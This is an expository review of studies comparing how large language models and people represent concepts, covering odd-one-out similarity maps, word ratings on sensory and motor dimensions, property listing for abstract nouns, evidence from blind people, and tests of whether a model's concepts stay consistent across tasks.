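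In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-3.5 with the names and short descriptions of three objects and asked which was the odd one out. They told it to answer first and explain afterwards, and a program read the choice from the first sentence. They showed Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a vision-language model, three photographs side by side, as people had seen them, and it gave the position of the odd one out. A tester should vary the order of the objects, because a model may favour whichever comes first.

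Zheng and colleagues devised the usual method for turning such choices into a map, called *Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding*. It gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative, and each position in the list is a dimension of the map. The similarity *S* of two objects is a sum of products, as in Continuous Bag-of-Words, and the chance that objects *i* and *j* go together, leaving *k* as the odd one out, is

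$$S_{ij}=\sum_f x_{if}\,x_{jf},\qquad P(\{i,j\})=\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}$$

Here is an invented map with two dimensions.

| Object | Animal | Outdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Crow | 1 | 1 |
| Owl | 2 | 1 |
| Taxi | 0 | 1 |

The crow and the owl have a similarity of 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3, and the taxi has a similarity of 1 to each of them. The chance that the crow and the owl go together is e³/(e³ + e + e) ≈ 20.1/25.5 ≈ 0.79. The other two pairs each have a chance of just under 0.11.

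Deleting a dimension shows how much it contributed to a choice. Without "outdoor", all three similarities fall by 1 and the chance stays at 0.79, because a property that all three objects share equally does not favor any pair. Without "animal", the three similarities are equal and the chance drops to a third. The formula thus allows for context, since "animal" matters a lot when the third object is a taxi but would hardly matter if it were a dog.

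To fit the map, a program starts from random numbers and adjusts them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on the size of the numbers:

$$L=-\sum_{t}\log P(\text{choice}_t)+\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{f}x_{if}$$

The penalty drives most numbers to zero, so only a few dimensions matter for each object. It also helps make the dimensions readable. Rotating the whole map leaves every similarity unchanged, so the choices alone cannot determine which direction stands for "animal". Requiring numbers that are never negative and mostly zero rules out many of these rotations. The resulting dimensions tend to group objects that have something obvious in common, and researchers name each dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

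The number of dimensions depends on a cut-off that the researcher chooses, and different starting numbers lead to somewhat different maps. In *VICE*, Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) reduced both problems by estimating how uncertain each number in the map is and keeping a dimension only if more than five objects score reliably above zero on it. With typical settings, their formula gives about 12 million triplets as enough to guarantee that a map of 1,854 objects in 66 dimensions does at most ten percentage points worse on new triplets than on those used to fit it. That is more than twice the human data, but the guarantee covers the worst case, and testing the map on held-out triplets is a more practical check.

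### What the maps of GPT-3.5 and Gemini contained

Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million choices from each of the two models, both from 2023, and fitted a map to each set of choices. Predictions stopped improving at about 60 dimensions, and the researchers kept 66 to match the human map.

Both models' maps grouped objects by kind. The researchers took 1,112 objects from 18 categories, such as tools, vehicles and musical instruments. They removed one object at a time, averaged the positions of the remaining members of each category, and assigned the removed object to the nearest average. This put 83.4% of objects in the right category on GPT-3.5's map, 78.3% on Gemini's and 87.1% on the human map, compared with about 10% for guessing. However, the object descriptions made the task easier for GPT-3.5 because they often name the object's category. In the THINGS list that Studdiford and colleagues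 reproduce, for example, the definition of a banjo begins with "a stringed instrument". A baseline that compared only the words in the descriptions would show how much the model itself contributed.

The models' maps also shared many dimensions with the human one, including several for animals, food and electronics. Each map had 66 dimensions, and 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's correlated at more than 0.4 with a human dimension. The dimensions found only in the human map were mostly colours and shapes, such as white, red, black, tubular and spherical. The models had narrower categories instead, such as vegetables, livestock and headwear. People's choices also drew on more dimensions per object. Keeping 7 to 13 per object preserved nearly all of the human map's predictive power, compared with 3 to 8 for GPT-3.5 and 2 to 10 for Gemini.

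Some of this difference must come from the input, since a photograph shows one object in one colour and GPT-3.5 was given only a general description. Du and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1, a text-only model, by replacing the descriptions with detailed captions of the photographs. Dimensions for colour and texture then appeared in the map they derived from its hidden states, and the correlation between its similarities and people's rose from 0.49 to 0.53. A vision-language model wrote the captions, so Llama's input still depended indirectly on vision. The input cannot explain the whole difference, however, because Gemini was given the photographs themselves and still had no dimension for red or black.

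A model may know about a property even if the matching dimension is missing, because the map shows only which properties influence its choices when the prompt doesn't tell it what to focus on. In one example, people chose by redness and GPT-3.5 did not, but it made the same choice as people once the prompt told it to focus on colour.

The fitting method does not seem to create sensible dimensions from random data. When the researchers ran the whole procedure on random vectors, they could not interpret any of the dimensions they inspected. They also tried a network that had learned from images alone, and most of its dimensions were visual, so the method can find visual dimensions where they exist. The names of the dimensions are less certain. Ten of the researchers proposed labels, but the descriptions a Gemini model later produced often did not match the resulting names. For example, it described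 the dimension they called "modern life-related" as modes of transportation.

In this study, GPT-3.5's map predicted 56.7% of the model's own new choices and Gemini's predicted 63.4%, close to the 64.1% of people's new choices that the human map predicted. These figures don't measure how closely the models' choices matched people's. A model whose choices were consistent but quite unlike people's could score just as high. The noise ceilings also differed, at 65.1% for GPT-3.5, 73.8% for Gemini and 67.2% for people. After correction for chance, both models' maps captured about 74% of what was predictable and the human map captured 91%. GPT-3.5's low ceiling is surprising because the researchers had set the randomness of its answers almost to zero. When they repeated a question, it still gave its most common answer only about 65% of the time.

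### Do the choices reflect the hidden states?

Researchers often want to use a model's choices as a stand-in for internal states they cannot see. To test whether this works, Du and colleagues measured the similarities between 48 objects in two open models, once from the models' choices and once from their internal vectors. The table gives the correlations between the two sets of similarities.

| Model | Choices with internal vectors | Choices with people | Internal vectors with people |
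|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The researchers think these results support using choices to study closed models. But a correlation of 0.55 means the two sets of similarities share only about 30% of their variance, so the choices are a rough guide at best.

The choice of internal vectors may also have lowered the correlations. For Llama, the researchers averaged the final layer over every token of the description, and other layers or positions might have matched the choices better. For Qwen2-VL, they took vectors from the part of the network that processes images, before the language model processes them. The correlation of 0.38 is therefore between the image network's output and the whole system's choices, so it does not show that the hidden states of Qwen2-VL's language model match its choices poorly.

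### What makes a model's map more human

Comparing a handful of models cannot show why some judge similarity more like people than others do. Studdiford and colleagues could look for reasons across 77 open models, each of which gave 35,000 judgements about 128 concepts. They asked which of two items is more like a third, which yields less information per answer than asking for the odd one out of three. If a model picks the taxi as the odd one out from a crow, an owl and a taxi, it judges the crow and the owl to be more alike than either of the other pairs. If it is asked whether the owl or the taxi is more like the crow and picks the owl, it has compared only two of the three pairs.

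Because the question was different, the researchers needed a different fitting method, which placed the concepts in 30 dimensions. When they applied both methods to the same human judgements of 77 concepts, the two maps were almost identical (*R*² = 0.99). The choice of method therefore made little difference, but this check did not test the effect of changing the question.

The paper's rule for the number of judgements needed contains an error. It is given as *n* × *d* × (log₂ *n*)², where *n* is the number of concepts and *d* the number of dimensions, and the paper puts the minimum at 26,900 judgements. With the square, the rule would require 188,160. Without it, 128 × 30 × 7 gives 26,880, which must be the intended calculation. An appendix gets 31,288 from a different calculation, which works only with base-10 logarithms. None of these figures is exact, because the theory behind the rule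 gives the requirement's growth with the number of concepts and dimensions only up to a constant factor. The researchers also made a direct check, which is more reassuring. They collected 1.2 million judgements on all 1,854 objects from their best model, and its agreement with people on the 128 concepts did not change meaningfully.

They then tested which properties of a model were associated with a more human-like map, first one property at a time and then with the others held constant.

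| Property | On its own | With the others held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Higher scores | Strongest predictor, adding about 0.13 to the score |
| Length of the hidden-state vectors | Correlation of 0.54 | Higher scores |
| Size of the attention mechanism's components | Correlation of 0.30 | No clear effect |
| Number of parameters | Correlation of 0.45 | No clear effect |
| Training on images | No clear effect | Lower scores, by about 0.10 |

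The abstract lists the size of the attention components (heads) among the strongest predictors, but the joint analysis does not support this. It also says that parameter count has limited influence. But larger models did score higher, and the effect disappeared only when the analysis accounted for other properties, several of which tend to grow with size. The result for image training is based on few models. Studdiford and colleagues stress that all this evidence is correlational, and that establishing causes would require training models that differ in one property at a time. They found similar results with 213 emotion words, so the pattern is not limited to concrete objects.

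Developers had released versions of a few models from successive stages of training. OLMo 2 13B's score rose from 0.30 for the base version to 0.39 after training on example answers, which teaches a model to give the kind of answer a prompt asks for. Later stages, which used preferences and automatically checked rewards, raised it only to 0.41. Across models, the scores also correlated at 0.68 with a benchmark of instruction-following. Both results fit the suspicion that part of the improvement from tuning is in how models answer rather than in their concepts.

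### Newer models, and time to reason

In the most direct recent test, *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how well models' choices agreed with people's. They showed the photographs from 453,642 triplets to three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model from 2025. The models had to answer immediately in one condition and reasoned step by step first in another. The researchers also trained each model on 80,000 human choices, each with a written explanation based on the dimension that seemed to have mattered most to people.

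| Model | Answered at once | Reasoned first | Trained on human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

Guessing would score 33.3%, and the noise ceiling is 68.7%. The models covered 11 to 23% of the gap between the two when they answered at once and 54 to 62% when they reasoned first. Reasoning raised their raw scores by 12 to 18 percentage points, a much larger difference than model size made.

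Two of the earlier studies may therefore have underestimated how closely a model can match people, because GPT-3.5 had to answer before explaining and the 77 open models could give only a name. But reasoning also changes what the test measures. People can usually answer such questions at a glance, while a model that writes several paragraphs first may be working out what most people would say, which is a different skill from judging which things are alike.

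E and colleagues also tested whether a hint would help, as it had in the example of GPT-3.5 and redness. They told the smallest model which dimension had mattered most to people in each triplet, and its agreement with people fell from 53.4% to 49.0%. The redness example therefore shows that a hint can change a model's choice, but not that hints generally make models choose more like people.

These versions of Qwen3-VL are small, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest closed models of late 2026. Broader tests show mixed progress. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared arrangements based on ratings of words, and found GPT-4 and three later models closer to people than GPT-3.5. *CogGym* (2026) covers many kinds of psychological experiment. On those presented as text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.59 for its fit to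 people's average answers and GPT-5.2 scored 0.51, while GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 0.52. The human reference was 0.93. On this measure, the newer models are hardly more like people than GPT-4o, though they are much better at solving problems.

The format of the items matters for newer systems too. *Aligned Machine* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn a text or a picture into a single vector, often for use in search. The models that handle both matched people's judgments most closely when comparing two pictures and least closely when comparing two texts, so a good score on pictures doesn't show that a model would do as well on words.

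### Does the model only repeat human judgements?

All of these models learned from text that people wrote, and people often write that crows and owls are birds. The models' agreement with people might therefore show only that they reproduce human judgements from their training data.

The evidence is against the models having memorised the published human choices. Most triplets in the human data have only one recorded answer, so a model that had memorised those answers could score well above the noise ceiling, which limits only models that must predict them. Qwen3-VL scored far below the ceiling.

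A more plausible version of the objection is that agreement reflects which words occur together. Text-derived vectors scored 49% in the study by Zheng and colleagues, which is more than Qwen3-VL scored when it answered immediately. When it reasoned first, Qwen3-VL scored only three to six points higher than the vectors. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different triplets. Static word embeddings also did well in the study of 77 models. Much simpler systems can therefore produce most of the agreement seen in these tests.

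A model can learn an arrangement of concepts from people and still have that arrangement itself. Children learn from other people that whales are not fish, and the fact still becomes part of their concept of a whale. A model that answers sensibly about triplets nobody has ever discussed must be applying some general pattern, wherever that pattern came from.

The objection does succeed against a more ambitious claim by Du and colleagues, that the similarity between models and people "suggests a convergence beyond data covariance", meaning that it goes deeper than an overlap in what the two learned from. Text is largely a record of how people sort the world, so a model that learns from it has not arrived at the human arrangement independently. For a text-only model, agreement with people is better evidence of how much of that arrangement can be learned from language.

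A stronger test would use only triplets on which word vectors and most people disagree. If a model's choices matched most people's on those triplets, word co-occurrence could not easily explain them. The researcher would need to select the triplets using one group's judgments and score the model against another group's, to avoid counting chance disagreements.

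## Asking models to rate words and list properties

The odd-one-out task shows which things a model groups together, but researchers have to infer which properties led to the grouping. Psychologists have two older procedures for asking about properties directly. In a rating task, the researcher names a dimension and the person rates a word on it, for example by scoring from 0 to 5 how much they experience *lemon* by smelling. In a property-listing task, the person writes down whatever comes to mind for a word, and a coder sorts the answers into categories such as sensations and feelings.

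Models do much better at rating words than at listing their properties, and researchers disagree more about how to interpret these results than about the results themselves. A rating question specifies which information to use, so a good score shows that the model can supply that information when asked. A listing task leaves open which properties to mention, so a model could contain the information that grief feels heavy in the chest and still write "funeral, loss, mourning, death".

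### Ratings on eighteen dimensions

Qihui Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate words on 18 dimensions. Seven came from the Glasgow norms, including pleasantness, size and imageability, which is how easily a word calls up a mental picture. The researchers call these seven "non-sensorimotor" because the questions don't name a sense or a part of the body. The other eleven came from the Lancaster norms and cover six senses, including sensation inside the body, and actions with five parts of the body. For these eleven, the researchers used the 4,442 words that appear in both sets of norms. The prompt explained the dimension and listed words, and the model returned a number for each word. Each model rated the lists four times.

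GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for concreteness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for action with the hand or arm. All four models did significantly worse on the senses and actions, taken together, than on the seven other dimensions.

People also differ more on some dimensions than on others, so the researchers made a second comparison. They correlated the ratings from each model run with those of individual people, correlated those people's ratings with one another, and tested whether the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

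| Model | Non-sensorimotor | Senses | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| All four | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

Failing to find a shortfall does not show that there is none, especially when few people are compared. But the difference in sample size made the main result harder to obtain, because the test was stricter on the dimensions where the models did best. The Glasgow norms supplied so many pairs of people that a shortfall of 0.08 standard deviations counted against Gemini on concreteness. With the much smaller Lancaster samples, GPT-4 could fall short by 0.11 on sensations inside the body and still pass.

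Only GPT-4 succeeded on any of the senses or actions, and most of its failures there were small. It fell 1.11 standard deviations short on hearing but no more than 0.36 on any other sense or action. On vision, touch and hand or arm action, it agreed with individual people slightly more than they agreed with one another, which can happen when a model gives something like an average answer. The other three models fell short by at least 1.25 standard deviations on every sense. PaLM may have done poorly partly because it had trouble with the task itself, since it returned usable sensory ratings for only 2,474 of the words.

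The decline from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor is also less steady than the totals suggest. Representational similarity analysis compared how words are arranged relative to one another in the models' and people's ratings. On this measure, the two OpenAI models matched people almost as well on the senses as on the non-sensorimotor dimensions, with a difference of about 0.02, but their match on actions was about 0.21 lower. For the Google models, the senses and actions were both more than 0.2 lower and did not differ significantly. This analysis had no human benchmark for each group of dimensions, so part of the drop could reflect disagreement among people.

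Qihui Xu's group suggests that text describes actions less often than sensations, or that people learn about actions mainly by performing them. The wording of the question also matters. On a separate set of norms, GPT-4's ratings of objects for grasping correlated with people's at 0.88, compared with 0.66 for hand or arm action in the Lancaster norms. The two sets contain different words, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But GPT-4 lacked a body in both tests, so that cannot explain why it did so much better in one of them.

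### Did training on images help?

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images as well as text. If this explains its lead over GPT-3.5, GPT-4 should have gained most on dimensions related to vision. Qihui Xu and colleagues measured each dimension's visual content by correlating people's ratings on it with their ratings of vision. The correlation was 0.69 for imageability and 0.62 for concreteness, but close to zero for taste and action with the torso. The researchers then calculated how much better GPT-4 matched people than GPT-3.5 did on each dimension. Visual content accounted for 70% of the variation in these gains and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

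Training on images could explain the result, but so could a general improvement if the older model was weakest on the visual dimensions. GPT-3.5's pleasantness ratings already correlated with people's at 0.90, which left little room for improvement. For concreteness, the correlation rose from 0.71 with GPT-3.5 to 0.93 with GPT-4. A larger model with more text and better tuning might have improved as much without training on images. The analysis also rests on only 18 data points, which are not independent because imageable words tend to be concrete.

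Two of the group's other results make vision a less convincing explanation. DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. Gemini, which Google trained on images, fell short of the human benchmark on all eleven senses and actions.

### Listing what comes to mind

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave a property-listing task to 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used abstract nouns, which are the hard case for grounded cognition because it ties meaning to experience. The experience behind *justice*, for example, might include the anger of being cheated or the look of a courtroom.

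The human lists came from Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer (2018). *The Semantic Content of Abstract Concepts* asked 60 German speakers at Ulm University to list about four properties, situations or associations for each of 50 words, so each word got answers from ten people. Two coders sorted the answers. For *sympathy*, they would count "hug" as sensorimotor, "friends" as social, "joy" as an internal state and "sun" as a verbal association, meaning something that merely goes with the word. Chlapanis and colleagues gave the models English translations of 293 of the nouns and asked ten times for four properties of each. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, sorted the answers.

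| | Sensorimotor | Internal state | Social | Verbal association | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7% | 32.5% | 7.8% | 26.0% | |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.1% | 13.5% | 10.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.4% | 13.5% | 7.8% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.2% | 7.6% | 9.1% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

The models mentioned feelings and other internal states less than half as often as people did, and relied more on associated words. Their share of sensorimotor properties was about the same as people's. But a model can match people's totals and still differ from them on individual words. For example, people tend to list many sensations and movements for *fitness* and many feelings for *criticism*, and a model that did the reverse would have the same totals. The last column therefore compares the shares word by word. For each category, the researchers correlated the model's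 shares with people's across all 293 words, then averaged the four correlations.

No model scored above 0.38 in this test, and the researchers put the human ceiling at 0.97. Larger models did no better. Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, and the small Qwen3 8B scored highest. The models' lists resembled one another much more than they resembled people's.

A second experiment used words and human answers from a 2024 study by Kelly and colleagues. The best score on its 235 abstract words was 0.37, against a ceiling of 0.92. The same models scored between 0.36 and 0.53 on 119 concrete words, where the ceiling was also 0.92, so their lists for concrete words were still far from people's. Chlapanis and colleagues nevertheless describe the gap as specific to abstract concepts, because the models did better on concrete words.

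### How well the listing gap holds up

The most obvious weakness of the first experiment is translation. Harpaintner and colleagues dropped three ambiguous German words, but translating the others can introduce new ambiguities. For example, one of their nouns translates to *present*. It almost certainly means the present time, since they excluded concrete things, but a model could reasonably answer "ribbon" and "birthday", as if it meant a gift.

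The students and the models also saw different examples in their instructions. One of the students' two examples was "hallucination", with the properties "colorful", "loud" and "hearing voices". The models saw "sympathy", with one property from each category. When Chlapanis and colleagues gave tuned models extra examples that favoured one category, that category's share rose by only three or four percentage points, so the examples can't explain why the models mentioned internal states so rarely.

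The second experiment used English instructions and found a similar gap, which suggests that translation is not the main cause. But participants in this experiment had to give clues that would let a partner guess the word, and were told not to list whatever came to mind. The low scores therefore show that models also define words differently from people, but they don't show what models bring up spontaneously.

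Sorting the answers is partly a matter of judgement. Two of the researchers labelled 2,077 of the models' properties by hand and agreed on 68.9% of them. Their Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and where 1 is perfect, was 0.59. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the human labels about as often, at 67.2%, and replacing its labels with the human ones changed the models' scores by only about 0.01 on average. But other people, working in German, had labelled the students' answers, so a difference between the two teams' labelling could still have lowered every score. The missing control is a new group of English speakers who get the models' prompt and have their answers labelled by Gemini.

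The ceiling of 0.97 also looks too high. It estimates how well two groups of ten people would agree, and Chlapanis and colleagues had to calculate it from published averages because they lacked the individual answers. For the second experiment they had those answers and could measure the agreement directly. With about 30 people per word, it came to 0.92. Smaller groups should agree less. The *Spearman-Brown formula* predicts the agreement *r′* between groups *k* times as large as groups that agree at *r*:

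$$r'=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

For groups a third of the size, this gives (0.924/3)/(1 − 0.924 × 2/3) = 0.80. The two experiments used different words and categories, so 0.80 is only a rough guide to agreement in the first. But an agreement of 0.97 is hard to believe, because ten students who wrote about 3.4 properties each produced only about 34 answers per word. Chance alone will often make a share calculated from so few answers wrong by seven percentage points.

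The best model reaches less than half of even the lower ceiling. A single person's performance is arguably a fairer standard for one model than a group average. By the same formula, two individuals in the second experiment would agree at only about 0.29, and one person's single set of clues would correlate at about 0.52 with the average of 30 others. The models missed even that target, which is much lower than 0.92, although each had ten attempts. Pooling the answers of all 21 models in the first experiment raised the correlation only to 0.39.

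The prompt made a noticeable difference. Asking Claude Opus 4.6 to write the first things an ordinary person would think of raised its score from 0.27 to 0.34, and asking it for twelve properties instead of four raised it to 0.35. GPT-5.4's score hardly changed in either case. Asking the models to recall moments when they had experienced the thing made all three frontier models' answers less like people's. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.26 to 0.16.

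The highest scores came from base models. These models cannot reliably follow chat instructions, so the researchers gave them three worked examples and let them continue the list.

| Model, with three examples to continue | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The tuned version of Gemma had scored only 0.27 with the original chat prompt and its single example. Two more examples raised the score to 0.31, and letting the model continue the list instead of answering a chat message raised it to 0.37. Both base versions also mentioned internal states more often than their tuned versions did. Studdiford's group found the opposite with similarity judgements, where tuning brought models much closer to people. The tasks may explain the difference, because continuing a list of words is close to what a base model learns to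 do. In that case neither result is strong evidence about whether tuning changes a model's concepts. Two pairs of small models are also too few to show that base models generally list properties more as people do.

Several of these checks narrow the gap, but none closes it. Models' lists still differ from people's in a consistent direction. The size of that difference is uncertain, and a single figure such as 0.38 gives a false impression of precision.

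### The same models as raters

Chlapanis and colleagues also had the 21 models rate 751 English nouns that people had rated for Troche and colleagues in 2017. On each of 14 dimensions, raters scored from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with a statement such as "I relate this word with human emotion". Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average correlation of 0.76 with the human ratings. A second group of people would reach about 0.87, and the true population averages about 0.93.

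These newer models gave better sensory ratings than the models tested in 2023. On colour, taste and smell, touch, visual form and sound, the six best raters had average correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. All six accept images, but Qwen3 8B, which learned from text alone, reached 0.81. The poor sensory ratings of GPT-3.5 and PaLM therefore look more like a limit of those models than of language. The 2017 ratings are public, so the newer models may have seen them, and the two studies asked somewhat different questions. Even so, a text-only model can evidently give sensory ratings fairly close to people's.

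Models still do poorly on movement. The same six models scored between 0.12 and 0.58 on self-motion, the only motor dimension, where the human ceiling is at least 0.75. The lack of a body is again a poor explanation for the differences between models, since Gemma 3 12B scored 0.69 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12, and neither has a body. Perhaps some models rated whether things move by themselves, while others rated the rater's own movements. Small models had a similar problem with the senses, where Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.16. This negative correlation is worse than guessing and suggests that the model misinterpreted the question or the scale.

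Chlapanis and colleagues compared rating and listing on the 93 nouns and three kinds of property that both experiments covered. On average, the models reached 78% of the human ceiling when they rated the words and 32% when they listed properties. A more realistic ceiling for listing would put the listing figure nearer 40%, still about half the rating figure. The researchers conclude that models have the relevant information but don't use it as people do when nobody specifies a dimension. They also found features inside two Gemma models that track some of the dimensions.

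This reading is reasonable, but it treats a list as a fairly direct view of what a concept contains. Psychologists are more cautious about people's lists. *The semantic richness of abstract concepts* warns that such lists reflect regularities in how people describe a concept and don't reproduce the concept exactly, partly because some of what people know is hard to put into words. The same caution applies to a chatbot, which is trained to be informative. It may write "liberty" and "rights" for *freedom* because these look like better answers than "relief". The modest gain from asking Claude Opus 4.6 to answer as an ordinary person suggests such habits account for some of the gap.

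### What people learn about appearance without seeing

A low sensory rating seems to show what a model lacks because it has never seen or touched anything. Researchers can check this by studying people who have been blind since birth or early childhood, since they hear much the same language as sighted people.

Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, asked 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers to rate how far *people* experience the things named by 100 nouns, including *lemon*, through each of the six senses used in the Lancaster norms. The average rating for vision was 4.09 out of 5 in the blind group and 4.36 in the sighted group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The blind group rated touch higher than the sighted group did.

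The change from "you" to "people" resembles the one that Qihui Xu's group had to make for ChatGPT models. In an English pilot by Speed and colleagues, ratings from the two wordings correlated above 0.97, so it seems fair to compare a model's answers about people with norms that asked about "you". The wording may matter more for someone who lacks the sense in question. Speed and colleagues report that when an earlier study asked deaf people about their own experience, they gave lower ratings for hearing than hearing people did.

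Blind and sighted participants gave similar visual ratings on average but disagreed about particular words. Across the 100 nouns, the two groups' visual ratings correlated at only 0.55, compared with 0.93 for touch and 0.94 for smell. Noise doesn't explain the low correlation, because ratings within each group were consistent enough to allow a correlation of about 0.9. The blind group rated satin as more visual than the sighted group did, and perfume as less visual, perhaps because they don't know the bottles. On these words, a model whose visual ratings correlated with sighted people's at 0.55 would match them about as well as the blind participants did.

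Questions about specific features give similar results. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that blind and sighted adults make nearly the same similarity judgements about visual words such as *sparkle* and *glimpse*. Blind people also know that orange is more like yellow than like green. The two groups differ in some details, however. Speed and colleagues describe a study by Kim, Elli and Bedny in which both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only the sighted group ranked bears above cows. In another study, by Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups.

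Blind people's lists of properties also differ from sighted people's. Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025), in *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, asked 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers to list at least five features of each of 60 things. The lists overlapped a good deal, and the blind group mentioned about as many perceptual features overall. But they mentioned the size of animals and the colours of animals and large objects less often, and animal sounds more often. Sighted people described a yellow lion or a red cockscomb, whereas blind people said only that something was colourful.

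So people can know a fact about appearance from language and still make little use of it unless asked. This resembles the contrast between models' ratings and their lists, and it supports the idea that knowledge learned only through words is less likely to come to mind. The parallel is limited because these studies concerned missing vision, while the largest gap in the models' lists concerned feelings. Blind people have feelings, and researchers cannot remove a person's feelings to test what language alone would teach about them.

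The comparison with blind people also limits what researchers can conclude from ratings. Blind people rate vision much as sighted people do, so a gap between a model and people does not show that the missing knowledge requires experience. Their ratings do not show that text is enough either, because blind people can reason from touch, hearing and their own bodies. Researchers disagree about whether blind people learn facts about an animal's appearance from which words occur together or infer them from what kind of animal it is. Good visual ratings show only that a model can estimate how much people rely on sight, which a blind person can do too.

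Errors on specific details would be more revealing than an overall gap. If text-only models confused the sizes of bears and cows or failed to mention that lions are yellow, but otherwise similar models trained on images did not, the lack of images would be a plausible cause. If the text-only models got these details right, they would have learned from text what the blind participants had not learned from language, touch and hearing together.

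## Testing whether a concept stays the same across tasks and adapts to context

A good score on one kind of question is weak evidence that a model has a concept, because the model may have learned to answer little else. The gap between how models rate words and how they list properties suggests this. Someone who knows that lemons are sour can use that fact to describe a lemon, choose one for a sauce, or notice a mistake in a recipe. A model with the same concept should give compatible answers however a researcher asks about it. Its answers should also change with the context, since a cook and a juggler need different facts about a lemon.

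A system can easily keep a concept the same across tasks without adapting it to context, or do the reverse. A look-up table does the first, because it always gives the same answer, and a system whose answers depend on whatever words are nearby does the second.

### Carrying one concept through several questions

To test consistency, a researcher picks one fact or definition and bases every question on it. A set of questions about the sourness of lemons might look like this:

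| Question | Compatible answer |
|---|---|
| Does a lemon taste sour? | Yes |
| How sour are a lemon and an orange, from 0 to 10? | A higher number for the lemon |
| Which tastes more like a lemon, vinegar or honey? | Vinegar |
| Which fruit would make this sauce sharper? | A lemon, or another sour fruit |
| A recipe uses lemon juice to sweeten tea. Is anything wrong? | Yes |

Each question needs its own conversation, or the model can copy its earlier answers. The researcher should also count how often all the answers about one item are consistent. A model that scores 80% on each of the five questions might answer all five correctly for 80% of the items, or for only 33% (0.8⁵) if its errors are independent.

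Multiple-choice questions deserve the least weight. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) uses the same definition of a word in every task, whether the model has to recognise the word or produce it. A definition can point so clearly to the answer that a model can pick it from four options without having stored the word. The study therefore uses the recognition tasks only to filter items and bases its conclusions on the production tasks.

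To test flexibility, the researcher predicts which answers should change with the setting, then repeats the questions in different settings. A model told that someone is juggling should rank a lemon's weight above its taste, but still rate the lemon as sour. People's answers in the same settings show how large the change should be. Researchers can test hidden states in a similar way. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Ningyu Xu and colleagues (2025) used hidden states to predict ratings that depend on context.

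### Tools and reptiles

The best-known test of consistency used 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, measured the similarities among these 30 things with three tasks:

- **Features.** Belgian students had listed features in Dutch for an earlier study, and four raters had judged which features applied to which things.
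- **Triplets.** Eighteen workers on Mechanical Turk, answering in English, chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third.
- **Ratings.** Ten other sessions on the same site produced ratings from 1 to 7 for the similarity of all 435 pairs.

The researchers turned each set of answers into a three-dimensional map and compared the maps using a squared Procrustes correlation, which gives the share of variation in one map's distances that the other accounts for. For people, this share was 96% between the feature and triplet maps, 84% between the feature and rating maps, and 72% between the triplet and rating maps. The three maps agreed well even though the tasks, languages and countries differed.

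The group then gave GPT-3 the same tasks. They asked it five times to list the features of each thing, which produced 580 different features. They then asked whether each feature applied to each of the 30 things. GPT-3's ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in its other two maps. The next table compares GPT-3's maps with people's.

| GPT-3's map | People's features | People's triplets | People's ratings |
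|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Triplets | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

Suresh and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may lack the stable conceptual core that people have, because a transformer computes each word's representation from the surrounding text. The table supports a narrower conclusion: nearly all of the inconsistency came from GPT-3's ratings. Its features and triplets matched people's maps about as well as those maps matched one another, and shared 72% of their variation with each other, as did people's triplets and ratings. GPT-3 may simply have been bad at expressing similarity as a number from 1 to 7.

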